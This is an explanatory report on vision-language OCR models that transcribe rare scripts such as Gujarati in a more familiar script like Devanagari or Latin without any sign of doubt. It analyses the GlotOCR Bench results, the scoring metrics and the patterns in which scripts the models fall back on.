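# How vision-language models misread unfamiliar scripts: fluent output in a script they know, with no sign of doubt

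## What does it mean for a model to fail silently on an unfamiliar script?

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text into text that a computer can store and search. Many OCR systems are now vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and a written instruction and produce an answer one token at a time. A token is a short unit of text, such as a letter, a syllable or a common word. VLMs transcribe the Latin alphabet well, but when given a script that was rare or absent in their training data, they usually write fluent text in a different script that was common in that data.

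*GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on images of text in 158 scripts, including 100 texts in Gujarati, the script of the Indian state of Gujarat. Two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), GLM-OCR and FireRed-OCR, produced Gujarati script for none of the 100. A third, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced it for 46. Across these three and four other open-weight models, the most common script in the replies was Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Such a reply looks like any other transcription and contains no remark that the page was hard to read, so a person who knows neither script has no reason to doubt it.

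Other models read the same 100 images well. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite transcribed 98 almost perfectly, and dots.ocr transcribed 95 almost perfectly. A script is therefore unfamiliar only relative to a particular model and its training data.

### Scripts, languages and code points

A script is a writing system, which is distinct from a language. Hindi, Marathi, Nepali and Sanskrit all use Devanagari, and the Unicode Consortium's *The Unicode Standard* (2022) lists two dozen other languages that do. One of these, Kachchhi, also appears in Gujarati script, according to the handbook *Unicode Demystified*. People write Punjabi in Gurmukhi in the Indian part of Punjab and in Arabic script in the Pakistani part. A model may therefore have seen plenty of text in a language but hardly any in the script on the page, or plenty in the script but hardly any in the language.

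Computers store text as numbers, and the international standard Unicode gives each character its own number, or code point, which programmers write in base 16 after the prefix "U+". Unicode assigns code points by script, so the consonant *ga* has one number in Gujarati and another in Devanagari. Version 17.0 included 172 scripts (Unicode Consortium, 2025), and version 18.0 added three more in September 2026 (Linuxiac, *Unicode 18.0 Released with 13,007 New Characters*, 2026).

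Kargaran and colleagues sort their 158 scripts into three resource tiers by how common each is on the web. The high tier contains only Latin. The mid tier contains Arabic, Cyrillic, Devanagari, Han (Chinese characters), Japanese, Hangul (Korean), Greek, Hebrew and Thai, and the low tier contains the other 148, including Gujarati. Web prevalence is a proxy for how much of a script was in a model's training data, and the Gujarati results show how imprecise that proxy can be for any one model.

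### Two kinds of OCR system

Before VLMs, most OCR systems were built to recognise a known script, and many libraries and archives still use them. Tesseract and Kraken are two open-source examples. The developer fixes the system's alphabet before training. To read a page, the system first cuts it into lines. A neural network then works along each line and, for each narrow strip of the image, computes a probability for every character in the alphabet and for a blank, meaning no character. The system then merges repeated characters and drops the blanks. *OCR Improves Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2022) reports that Tesseract could recognise more than 100 languages and that users could train it on others, but each trained version still has a fixed list of characters.

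A VLM's image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors. The language model uses these vectors and the instruction to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which covers many scripts. It emits one token, adds it to its input, and repeats the calculation until it emits an end token. DeepSeek-OCR's vocabulary has 128,827 tokens. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) found that 3,426 of them are compatible with Arabic text and 862 with Greek. No list restricts the model to tokens that fit the script in the image, so the whole vocabulary remains available at every step.

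Karamolegkou and colleagues compared five VLMs with two traditional recognisers, Tesseract and Kraken, on 1,966 lines of Ancient Greek and 3,197 lines of Arabic from scanned printed books. Accuracy did not separate the VLMs from the traditional recognisers. On Arabic, Kraken, which had been trained on similar books, did best, with a median of 3.1 errors per 100 characters. Tesseract did worst, with 24.6, and the VLMs fell in between. But all five VLMs occasionally put Latin letters into Arabic lines, and some repeated themselves or inserted formatting code. Neither traditional recogniser did any of this, which the paper attributes to their tighter limits on alphabet and output length. The experiment shows that VLMs can write in a script that isn't on the page, which a recogniser limited to that script's alphabet cannot do. Because Greek and Arabic are both mid-tier scripts, it doesn't show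 how often this happens with rare ones.

A traditional recogniser can make the Gujarati error too. The Hindi version of Tesseract, run on a Gujarati page, can output only Hindi characters. But somebody had to choose the Hindi version, and that person can check the choice against the page. A general-purpose VLM accepts pages in any script, so nobody makes that choice.

### Two senses of "silent"

Kargaran and colleagues write that failure on rare scripts is not "silent", meaning that models keep producing text where they might have refused or expressed uncertainty. In their results, "silence" refers to a reply that is empty or contains only spaces.

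A machine-learning system fails silently when it keeps running and produces wrong output without alerting anyone. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) observes that these systems tend to do this when their inputs are unexpected, though we might hope that well-designed software would issue warnings. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) applies the term to diagnostic software, with examples such as malignant skin lesions that a classifier places deep among the benign ones.

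Silent failures matter because they take longer to discover. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent. Five of the 36 resulted from faults in how people had evaluated the system. All five were silent, and their median time to detection was 720 hours, compared with 72 hours for all 36. Five cases is a small sample, and the collection includes only incidents with documented harm, so its figures don't show how AI systems fail in general.

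When a model transcribes a Gujarati page in Devanagari, engineers would call the failure silent, but the benchmark would not. The benchmark uses "silent" for an empty reply, which an engineer would call a fairly loud failure because a blank where a page of text should be invites a second look. In the rest of this report, a silent failure is a wrong output with no sign that it is wrong, and an empty output is a reply with no text.

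The benchmark's instruction was to transcribe the text, wrap it in tags, and give no commentary or explanation. A model that followed it could not add a sentence of doubt, so the instruction accounts for some of the missing warnings. The model could still return an empty output or mark text as unreadable inside the tags. The results therefore measure behaviour under this kind of instruction, which anyone who wants clean text from thousands of pages is likely to write.

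### How to score a transcription

The usual measure of OCR quality is the character error rate (CER). It starts from the smallest number of single-character changes that turn the output into the true text. If these consist of S substitutions, D deletions and I insertions, and the true text has N characters, then in the version that Kargaran and colleagues use

CER = min(1, (S + D + I) / N).

The minimum caps the rate at 100%. Without it, a model that answered a six-letter word with a paragraph would score several thousand per cent and distort any average. The benchmark ignores spaces. It also scores each output in four forms (as written, reversed, in lower case, and without combining marks such as accents) and keeps the best result, so that small differences of convention do not count as errors.

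Writing "Gujarat" in Devanagari, as गुजरात, instead of in Gujarati script, as ગુજરાત, is an example of a script error. Both spellings have six code points, which represent the same letters and vowel signs in each script.

| Character | Gujarati | Devanagari |
|---|---|---|
| ga | U+0A97 | U+0917 |
| vowel sign u | U+0AC1 | U+0941 |
| ja | U+0A9C | U+091C |
| ra | U+0AB0 | U+0930 |
| vowel sign aa | U+0ABE | U+093E |
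| ta | U+0AA4 | U+0924 |

The Gujarati numbers come from the Unicode Consortium's *Gujarati* (2025), a chart of the script's characters. Each is 384 higher than its Devanagari counterpart because Unicode gives nine Indian scripts the same internal layout. This layout follows an Indian national standard and is meant to let software map a character in one script to its counterpart in another.

Suppose a model sees the Gujarati word and writes the Devanagari one. A Hindi reader would pronounce it correctly, but the output shares no code points with the true text. Correcting it takes six substitutions for six code points, so the CER is 100%. None of the benchmark's four forms lowers the CER. Reversing the string leaves it in Devanagari, Devanagari has no lower case, and removing the vowel signs only turns some substitutions into insertions.

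Two other measures accompany CER. Acc@5 is the share of outputs that are nearly perfect, meaning they have a CER of 5% or less, so a 40-character sentence can have at most two errors. Script accuracy (ScriptAcc) is the share of outputs in the correct script, whether or not the text is right. The three measures give the following results for single answers to the image of ગુજરાત.

| Output | CER | Passes Acc@5? | Correct script? |
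|---|---|---|---|
| ગુજરાત (correct) | 0% | yes | yes |
| Gujarati script, one letter wrong | 17% | no | yes |
| गुजरात ("Gujarat" in Devanagari) | 100% | no | no |
| भारत ("India" in Devanagari) | 100% | no | no |
| Nothing | 100% | no | no |

A right-script misreading is an answer in the correct script that does not match the image, while a cross-script hallucination is an answer in another recognisable script. ScriptAcc separates the two, but the second category covers very different answers. In the table, a faithful respelling of "Gujarat" in another script and a different word altogether score the same on every measure.

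Wrong-script output can take at least three forms. For a Russian sign with the word РЕСТОРАН ("restaurant"), RESTORAN would be a transliteration, which keeps the sounds but changes the letters. PECTOPAH would be a string of lookalikes, with each Cyrillic capital replaced by the Latin one of the same shape. HOTEL would be an invention, plausible on a sign but absent from this one. All three have a CER of 100%, but a transliteration or consistent lookalikes would be much more useful than an invention, because a simple program could recover most of the original from them, while the invention would make recovery impossible.

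Transliteration is hard to distinguish from lookalike substitution when a model transcribes Gujarati text in Devanagari. *Unicode Demystified* describes most of the letterforms as quite similar, except that Gujarati lacks the horizontal stroke that joins the tops of Devanagari letters. A model that only matched shapes could therefore spell many of the sounds correctly. Kargaran and colleagues record the script of each reply but do not examine what wrong-script replies contain. An easy partial check for this pair of scripts would be to add 384 to every Devanagari code point in the output and recompute the CER, which would fall to about zero for a transliteration but stay high for invented text.

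### Distribution shift, calibration and abstention

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Rabanser and colleagues describe the two as coming from a source probability distribution p and a target distribution q, and a shift has occurred when p and q differ. Many shifts do little harm, such as a change to fonts that resemble those in the training data. A Gujarati page is a severe shift for a model trained on almost no Gujarati.

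Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to each of 1,000 words, about 800 of them are correct. Even a model that misread nearly every Gujarati word would be well calibrated if its confidence in those words were close to zero. A VLM's confidence can be measured from the probabilities it computes for its tokens or by asking it how sure it is, and the two results may differ.

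Abstention means declining to answer, or marking part of an answer as unreadable, as when an editor prints "[illegible]" in place of a smudged word. It is useful only when it is selective, because a system that declined every page would make no errors but would transcribe nothing. Even then, a model that leaves an unreadable page blank gets no better a character error rate (CER) than one that invents fluent text. If the true text has N characters, an empty output needs N insertions to match it, so its CER is N/N, or 100%, the same as for the invented text.

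## How often does it happen, and in which models?

Averaged over the 158 scripts in GlotOCR Bench, fourteen models wrote in a recognisable but wrong script 68.4% of the time and returned nothing 6.0% of the time. No earlier benchmark covered most of the scripts in Unicode, so these figures from Kargaran and colleagues are the best available estimate of how often models fail this way. The averages give every script equal weight, and nearly all the scripts are rare. The error will hardly ever appear in scans of English or Hindi but may appear on almost every page of N'Ko or Mongolian.

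### How the benchmark works

The benchmark contains 16,375 short texts with their correct transcriptions. Of these, 4,000 are in Latin script, 400 each are in Arabic, Cyrillic, Devanagari and Han, and at most 100 are in any other script. Most of the texts are sentences of 30 to 100 characters. The researchers took them from a large multilingual collection and, where it didn't have enough, from sources such as Wiktionary, Wikisource and web crawls. For some scripts with little digital text, they converted texts from another writing system or used single words.

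A program then drew each text as an image. It randomly chose a Google Fonts font that could display every character, set the text on a plain white background, and tilted it by up to one degree. It also made a degraded version that imitates an old document, with textured paper, faded ink, warping and compression. The researchers inspected ten images per script. Where no text editor displayed a script reliably, they compared the images with Unicode's charts character by character.

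Twelve of the fourteen models are open-weight, and most of those specialise in OCR. The other two, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, are proprietary general-purpose models. All figures in the table below are percentages. The Acc@5 columns give the share of near-perfect transcriptions in each resource tier, and the last four columns break down all the outputs by script.

| Model | Acc@5, Latin | Acc@5, mid tier | Acc@5, low tier | Correct script | Wrong script | Artifact | Empty |
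|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.3 | 82.7 | 7.7 | 22.6 | 70.2 | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| dots.mocr | 93.1 | 78.1 | 7.7 | 16.1 | 50.2 | 17.4 | 16.3 |
| dots.ocr | 91.8 | 78.3 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 38.3 | 3.8 | 42.1 |
| HunyuanOCR | 85.3 | 73.9 | 3.4 | 11.5 | 68.2 | 20.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.5 | 67.1 | 0.8 | 11.8 | 70.1 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 1.6 | 17.6 | 72.1 | 9.4 | 0.9 |
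| olmOCR-2 | 90.5 | 63.8 | 0.3 | 14.4 | 81.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| RolmOCR | 89.6 | 61.8 | 0.2 | 13.3 | 78.9 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| LightOnOCR-2 | 89.8 | 51.6 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 79.2 | 11.6 | 0.9 |
| Nanonets-OCR2 | 88.6 | 51.1 | 0.2 | 11.1 | 78.6 | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 79.8 | 48.6 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 69.7 | 22.7 | 0.0 |
| FireRed-OCR | 83.6 | 46.5 | 0.2 | 8.3 | 62.4 | 16.6 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 76.2 | 39.7 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 63.7 | 26.2 | 3.6 |
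| GLM-OCR | 89.5 | 29.8 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 74.2 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Average | 87.6 | 60.0 | 2.3 | 12.5 | 68.4 | 13.1 | 6.0 |

### Why accuracy looks like a threshold

Every model transcribed at least three quarters of the Latin texts almost perfectly. Average Acc@5 falls by 27.6 points from Latin to the mid tier, and by another 57.7 points from the mid tier to the low tier. Kargaran and colleagues interpret the larger drop as a threshold, with models unable to read a script until they have seen enough of it in training, rather than as a steady decline in accuracy as training data becomes scarcer.

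The tier averages don't show whether accuracy declines steadily from script to script or drops sharply. The low tier runs from Tamil, which tens of millions of people read, to scripts that died out long ago, and a steady decline across all 148 could also produce an average of 2.3%. The scores for individual scripts are better evidence, and very few of them fall in the middle. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 7.7%, scoring between 63% and 99% on 12 scripts, between 1% and 32% on six, and zero on the other 130. dots.ocr had the same average, scoring 65% or more on 13 scripts, between 6% and 35% on three, and zero on the other 132.

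Acc@5 itself could produce part of this pattern. If a model gets 90% of characters right and its errors fall independently, a 50-character sentence has about an 11% chance of passing, because it can contain at most two errors. A model could therefore improve gradually at recognising characters while its Acc@5 stayed close to zero and then rose sharply. The character error rate (CER) has no such cut-off, and it also shows a wide gap. Gemini's average CER on the low tier was 79.0%. If it had made no errors on the 18 scripts where it had some success, its average CER on the other 130 would be 79.0 × 148 / 130, or about 90%. Allowing for a plausible number of errors on the 18 lowers that by only a few points, so near misses cannot account for most of the zeros.

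The threshold also differs between models. Gemini transcribed 82 of 100 texts in Odia, a script of eastern India, almost perfectly, while dots.ocr transcribed none that well. On Thaana, the script of the Maldives, dots.ocr reached that standard on 69 texts and Gemini on none. Differences in training data explain these results more easily than differences in how hard the scripts are to read, because a harder script should have caused trouble for both models. However, Kargaran and colleagues did not measure how much of each script was in the models' training data.

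Machines can read Newar and Sharada, given suitable training. *UniLipi* (2026) describes a model trained on manuscripts in 13 historical scripts of the Indian subcontinent, with a CER of 5.1% on Newar and 5.2% on Sharada. In GlotOCR Bench, no model wrote a single output in either script, although the benchmark's neat digital type should be easier to read than manuscripts.

Most models do poorly on many widely used scripts. Kargaran and colleagues name Ethiopic, Khmer and Sinhala as low-tier scripts with tens of millions of users. Ten of the fourteen models did not transcribe a single Ethiopic text almost perfectly, and ten did not manage it for any Khmer text. The best model on Ethiopic, dots.ocr, transcribed 65% of texts almost perfectly, and the best on Khmer, Gemini, transcribed 28%. dots.ocr transcribed more than half of the texts almost perfectly in 23 of the 158 scripts, Gemini in 22,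 olmOCR-2 in seven and GLM-OCR in three.

### What the models wrote instead

The researchers classified the outputs with GlotScript, a program that identifies the dominant script of a text. An artifact is an output that the program could not assign to any script, such as a string of repeated digits, a loop of punctuation marks or leftover formatting codes.

On average, 12.5% of outputs were in the correct script. The ten high- and mid-tier scripts account for about half of this, because the models nearly always recognised them. On the 148 low-tier scripts, the share was only about 7%. Output in the correct script can still contain the wrong text. GPT-4.1 used the correct script 17.6% of the time, but only about 6% of its transcriptions were almost perfect when every script counts equally.

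Cross-script hallucinations made up 68.4% of outputs, mostly in a few common scripts, above all Latin, Arabic and Devanagari. Artifacts and empty outputs made up 19.1%, and a person who couldn't read the script would still notice most of them.

The typical model in this test almost never left a page blank, but 42.1% of outputs from dots.ocr were empty and 38.3% were in the wrong script. olmOCR-2 and four other models had an empty rate of 0.0%, and 81.7% of olmOCR-2's outputs were in the wrong script. dots.ocr alone accounts for half of the average empty rate, and the average for the other thirteen models is 3.2%.

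Models that read more accurately were not more likely to return nothing when they could not read a page. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite matched dots.ocr's accuracy on the low tier and recognised more scripts than any other model, yet only 0.5% of its outputs were empty and 70.2% were in the wrong script. GPT-4.1 had similar rates, at 0.9% and 72.1%. The newer version of dots.ocr, dots.mocr, has the same low-tier accuracy as the original, but its empty outputs fell to 16.3% and its wrong-script outputs rose to 50.2%. The newer version is therefore worse for someone who wants a warning about unreadable pages.

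The problem also affected some common scripts. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 did not produce Hebrew script for any of the 100 Hebrew texts, even though Hebrew is in the mid tier. But every model used the correct script for Latin at least 98% of the time.

For 103 scripts, no model ever wrote in the correct one. The strength of this evidence depends on how many texts each script had. Thirty-six of the 103 had the full 100, including N'Ko and Adlam, used in West Africa, and Ol Chiki, used in India. A model with a 3% chance of choosing the right script each time would miss all 100 only about once in twenty tests, so the true rate for these scripts is probably below 3% for each model. Nüshu, a script from southern China, had only five texts, and a model that chose correctly 45% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of missing them all. Of the 158 scripts, 68 had fewer than 100 texts. Fourteen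 models failed on almost all of these, so luck is an unlikely explanation overall, but this is weak evidence about any one model on any one script.

### What the design leaves open

The instruction to add no commentary discouraged models from expressing doubt, and the scoring would have hidden some of the doubt they did express. If a model had answered a page of Khmer with "I cannot read this text", GlotScript would have identified the reply as Latin, and the benchmark would have counted the refusal as a cross-script hallucination. Kargaran and colleagues do not report how many such replies they found.

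A test of handwriting in Urdu, which uses Arabic script, suggests that refusals may be rare. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 declined to transcribe five of 2,465 images (0.2%), each time explaining in English that the handwriting was too hard to read. The researchers judged the five images unusually difficult even for a fluent reader of Urdu. The refusals were therefore justified, but GlotOCR Bench's method would have classed all five English replies as wrong-script output. A refusal rate of 0.2% would barely change the benchmark's figures, though the rate could be higher for scripts that the model can't read at all.

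The researchers also did not measure fluency. They describe the wrong-script outputs as fluent-looking, but a well-formed Hindi sentence and a jumble of Devanagari letters would both count as hallucinations, and they write in the abstract that models sometimes produce "random noise". The 68.4% is therefore an upper limit on how often models produced fluent text in the wrong script, and the true figure could be much lower. The researchers did not record the models' confidence either, so the results cannot show whether token probabilities would have revealed errors that the text gave no sign of.

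GlotScript looks only for the dominant script, so it can also miss smaller substitutions, such as Western digits throughout a page of Bengali words. *KhatianDoc* (2026), a test on Bengali land records, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini wrote Western digits instead of Bengali ones on 97 of 107 documents, even though the prompt used Bengali digits. The five other models scored on this task mostly kept to Bengali or mixed scripts. A number in Western digits may still be correct, so this can do less harm than a page of text in the wrong script.

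Artificial images bring other problems. Latin texts could appear in any of 1,907 font families, but at least half of the low-tier scripts had only one, and a model might do better or worse on those scripts in another typeface. The program could not set text vertically, so it laid out vertical scripts such as Mongolian in horizontal lines. Mongolian readers would find such a page odd, and the layout may have contributed to the models' complete failure on that script.

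For most scripts, though, results on clean images probably overstate the models' accuracy. The researchers tested six models on degraded images, and all six did worse. On Latin, GPT-4.1 lost 13.8% of its accuracy and olmOCR-2 lost 19.7%. Real documents can be harder still. *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (2026) tested several of the same models on archival pages in Lakota, a Native American language written in Latin script. GLM-OCR had a CER of 17.1%, dots.ocr 18.1% and Nanonets-OCR2 20.3%, compared with about 2% for each on the benchmark's Latin texts. Most of the errors were missing accents and other marks, which suggests that unfamiliar spelling contributed as well as the condition of the pages. The models still wrote in the right script, so these errors were not cross-script hallucinations.

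The choice of average also strongly affects how serious the problem appears. *Mobilizing the Archive* (2026) tested three of the benchmark's model families on artificial pages in more than 200 languages and 31 scripts. As in GlotOCR Bench, dots.ocr did best, with an average CER of 7.9%, which fell to 5.7% when the researchers reran outputs that got stuck in endless repetition. Both figures are far below its 82.6% on GlotOCR Bench's low tier, mainly because the study used fewer scripts and gave equal weight to languages, many of which share a common script such as Latin. An average over languages can therefore be very low even when a model fails completely on several scripts.

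### Where things stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published GlotOCR Bench results for the strongest public models, among them OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. The original test included two weaker proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is small and cheap, and GPT-4.1, which is several generations old. The 68.4% average therefore isn't an estimate for today's best models. It still matters to archives and libraries because they can download and run the open-weight models themselves. The Lakota study and *Mobilizing the Archive*, both from October 2026, tested dots.ocr.

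Recent scores on other OCR tests do not show how often models misread unfamiliar scripts. Roboflow's *OCR Benchmark* (2026), from a company that sells computer-vision tools, gives general OCR scores of 89.7% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high reasoning effort and 87.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The *BHL OCR Leaderboard* compares models on 2,165 pages of old natural-history books in English, German, French and Latin. It reports that some models invent text on nearly empty pages, so a model can make up text even when the script is familiar.

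Newer general-purpose models aren't always better at reading text, even in common scripts. *All-in-One Multilingual Scene Text Recognition with Script-aware Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists results for ten well-supported languages, scored by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and incorrect text. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 71.7, while the much older GPT-4o scored 73.4. On Arabic, the gap was wider, at 59.8 to 72.3. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 80.5, slightly above the older Gemini 1.5 Pro at 79.0. The comparison is rough because models in a company's range serve different purposes, but it is a reason not to assume that general progress has fixed the problem with rare scripts.

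The most detailed evidence on the visual errors of current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting mugs or reading distorted text. On a single attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly, Gemini 4 Neon 96.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.4%. The paper also grouped the questions into families of four similar versions and measured how often a model would answer all four versions correctly in four attempts at each. On the vision questions, GPT-6.2 Astra did this for 90.2% of families, Gemini 4 Neon for 77.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 for 62.4%.

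Across all 18 models, an AI judge attributed 73% of wrong answers to errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions and directions accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. Reading text caused fewer errors, but it was among the tasks on which models were least accurate and people most accurate. The researchers had selected questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the 73% describes this set of questions and not everyday use. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tested visual reasoning, attributed 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to perception.

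When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 on vision questions. If the same holds for unfamiliar scripts, letting a model reason for longer will do little to help it recognise letters it has never learned.

The exam also gives a rare measure of how often current models express doubt when they are wrong, though none of its questions tested unfamiliar scripts. Unlike GlotOCR Bench, it had no general instruction against commentary. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in only 7% of the failures that the judge examined, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%. A second AI judge gave lower figures of 6%, 10% and 26% respectively. Models declined to give any definite answer in only 4% of the cases they got wrong. The researchers did not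 check how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear whether a hedge from an Anthropic model is a useful warning.

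## Which familiar script does the model fall back on?

When models choose the wrong script, they most often choose Latin, Arabic or Devanagari. These are attractor scripts, meaning well-represented scripts that models fall back on when shown others. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that models map unfamiliar writing onto the nearest script in their training data, but "nearest" could mean a historical relative, a lookalike, or a script the model has seen very often.

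For each input script, the benchmark's tables list the two scripts that appeared most often in the replies. They give no percentages, so the first may account for nearly all the replies or only slightly more than the second. Among the 103 scripts that no model identified, Latin comes first for 46, Arabic for nine, Hebrew for eight, and Devanagari and Thai for seven each. Han comes first for three, and 14 other scripts share the remaining 23. Some of the 103 had only a few texts, but the 36 with a full 100 texts show much the same pattern. Latin, Arabic and Devanagari together come first for 58% of the 36 and 60% of the 103.

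The fallback script also depends on the model. For the other 55 scripts, the tables give separate results for two groups of seven models. When shown Vai, a West African script, one group most often wrote Shavian, an alphabet devised for English in the twentieth century, while the other most often wrote Latin.

### Historical relatives

In several common substitutions, models wrote a script related to the one they were shown. They mostly wrote Arabic for Syriac, and both scripts descend from Aramaic writing. They wrote Greek for Coptic, whose alphabet consists of Greek letters and a few Egyptian ones. They wrote Tamil for Grantha, a southern Indian script used to write Sanskrit, and Devanagari for Newa, a script from Nepal.

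The pattern is even clearer with Hebrew, which comes first for eight scripts: Imperial Aramaic, Palmyrene, Hatran, Nabataean, Elymaic, Inscriptional Parthian, Inscriptional Pahlavi and Kharoshthi. These scripts and the modern Hebrew alphabet all descend from Aramaic writing, although scholars are less certain about Kharoshthi.

Related scripts usually look alike, however, so these pairs can't show whether ancestry or appearance determines the substitute. Related scripts that look different are a better test. Brahmi is the ancestor of Devanagari, but its letters are simple geometric shapes, and its *ka* is a plus sign. Neither group of models often substituted Devanagari for Brahmi. One group mostly wrote Canadian Aboriginal Syllabics and Ethiopic, and the other wrote Latin and Hangul. Samaritan is a script for Hebrew and Aramaic whose letters look very different from modern Hebrew letters,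 and models mostly wrote Latin for it. Arabic descends from Nabataean and is far more common than Hebrew, yet models usually substituted Hebrew for Nabataean.

These cases suggest that shared ancestry matters little unless it also makes the scripts look alike. A model receives an image of the letters and has no direct access to their history.

### Lookalikes

Lisu, a script of south-western China, consists of upright and rotated Latin capitals. Both groups of models mostly transcribed it in Latin letters. Lisu letters have their own Unicode code points, so a model can match a letter's shape exactly and still output the wrong character.

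Tangut is a more informative case. Scholars in what is now north-western China invented its characters in the eleventh century. They look dense and square, like Chinese characters, but they are different characters. Both groups of models mostly wrote Han when shown Tangut, so a similar style may be enough to trigger a substitution even when the individual characters don't match.

Many of Indonesia's scripts descend from Brahmi but look very different from one another. For Javanese and the older Kawi, which have rounded, elaborate letters, the most common substitute was Khmer. For Balinese, it was Khmer in one group of models and Thai in the other. Batak, Rejang and Buginese have much simpler letters, and for all three the most common substitute was Latin, followed by Canadian Aboriginal Syllabics. The Canadian syllabics probably came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1, because the other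 twelve models almost never wrote that script even when it was on the page.

Appearance therefore explains more of the named pairs than ancestry does. But the evidence is weak, because these judgments of resemblance were made by eye after the results were known. Kargaran and colleagues describe some of the wrong output as "hallucinated lookalikes" in their conference abstract, but they did not measure how similar any two scripts look.

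### Frequency in training data

Latin is also the most common fallback for scripts that look nothing like it, including Ugaritic cuneiform, Anatolian hieroglyphs, and SignWriting, which uses pictures of hands and faces to write sign languages. The simplest explanation is that a model falls back on the script it has written most often when no other script matches the image better.

Latin is also a common wrong choice when the script is familiar. *Changing the Script Is Not Recovering the Answer* (2026) tested three models on multilingual questions about text in images. Among answers that scored zero, 9–15% for Thai questions and under 3% for Hindi questions were mainly in the wrong script, usually Latin. Most of the other failures were wrong answers in the right script.

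Frequency can't be the only factor, though, because Latin would then come first for almost every unfamiliar script, and it does so for fewer than half. The order of the other attractors doesn't follow frequency either. *NUSAAKSARA* (Adilazuarda, Wijanarko and colleagues, 2025) counted the tokens for each script in several models' vocabularies. Developers usually derive a vocabulary from a large sample of text, so a common script tends to get more tokens. The table compares two of these vocabularies with the number of unidentified scripts for which each attractor comes first.

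| Attractor | Comes first for | Tokens in Llama 3.1 | Tokens in Sailor-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 46 scripts | 97,272 | 94,601 |
| Arabic | 9 | 3,714 | 3,979 |
| Hebrew | 8 | 22 | 3,183 |
| Devanagari | 7 | 905 | 56 |
| Thai | 7 | 1,346 | 2,540 |
| Greek | 2 | 1,392 | 232 |
| Cyrillic | 0 | 6,515 | 4,149 |
| Hangul | 0 | 2,289 | 3,585 |

Only Latin has more tokens than Cyrillic in the table, yet Cyrillic is never the most common fallback. Token counts are a rough proxy for familiarity, since they reflect text rather than images, and GlotOCR Bench tested neither of the models these counts come from. The two vocabularies also differ widely in their counts for Hebrew and Devanagari, so a good test would need counts for each model tested.

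The model's choice of script could also depend on how often particular scripts are paired in its training data. Scholars often publish Ugaritic and other ancient texts in Latin transliteration, and people now write Marathi in Devanagari instead of the older Modi script. A model that had seen images of an old script beside text in a modern one might have learned to convert between them. Its Latin or Devanagari output would then be an attempt at transliteration rather than a default.

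### Substitutions that none of these explains well

Kargaran and colleagues report that models often confuse Hebrew with Thai, although the two scripts look quite different and are not closely related. The script accuracy scores suggest that a few models cause most of the confusion. The fourteen models failed to write Hebrew script in 253 of 1,400 replies, and 205 of these failures came from PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, DeepSeek-OCR-2 and FireRed-OCR. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 also never wrote Georgian or Armenian when shown them, and in its group of models Thai was the most common substitute for both. Thai may therefore be a fallback only for certain models, perhaps because of how their developers assembled the training data.

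The substitutions for Adlam are harder to explain. Models most often wrote Thai in its place, followed by Latin, but Adlam has no ancestor in common with Thai. Two brothers in Guinea invented it in the late 1980s to write Fulani. Like Adlam, N'Ko is a West African script invented in the twentieth century that runs from right to left with joined letters, but models mostly wrote Arabic for it. The loops in both Adlam and Thai letters might explain the choice of Thai, but with so many scripts to choose from, it's easy to find some resemblance after the fact.

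The paper gives conflicting results for Mongolian. Its text says that models most often wrote Arabic for both Mongolian and Old Uyghur, possibly because these vertical scripts resemble joined Arabic letters when laid out horizontally. Its table also lists Arabic for Old Uyghur, but it lists Han and Shavian for Mongolian. Until someone checks the original outputs, the Mongolian result can't count as evidence for any of the explanations.

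### Indonesian scripts in scanned books

Adilazuarda and colleagues also tested transcription on real pages. They scanned 75 books in eight Indonesian scripts and had experts transcribe short samples. The OCR test covered seven of these scripts, because Lampung has no Unicode encoding. They told the model which language or script to expect.

The study did not cap the character error rate (CER) at 100%, and the rate exceeded that level for every combination of model and script except one. GPT-4o had a CER of 44% on Jawi, a form of Arabic script used for Malay. The researchers report that most models either wrote in an entirely different script, such as Devanagari, or produced nonsense such as repeated strings. In one of their examples, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote Hindi.

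This confirms that models make the same kind of error on scanned pages, but the study doesn't count how often they produced Devanagari. Five of its scripts also appear in GlotOCR Bench, where Devanagari is not among the two most common substitutes for any of them. The two studies used different models and different kinds of image, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

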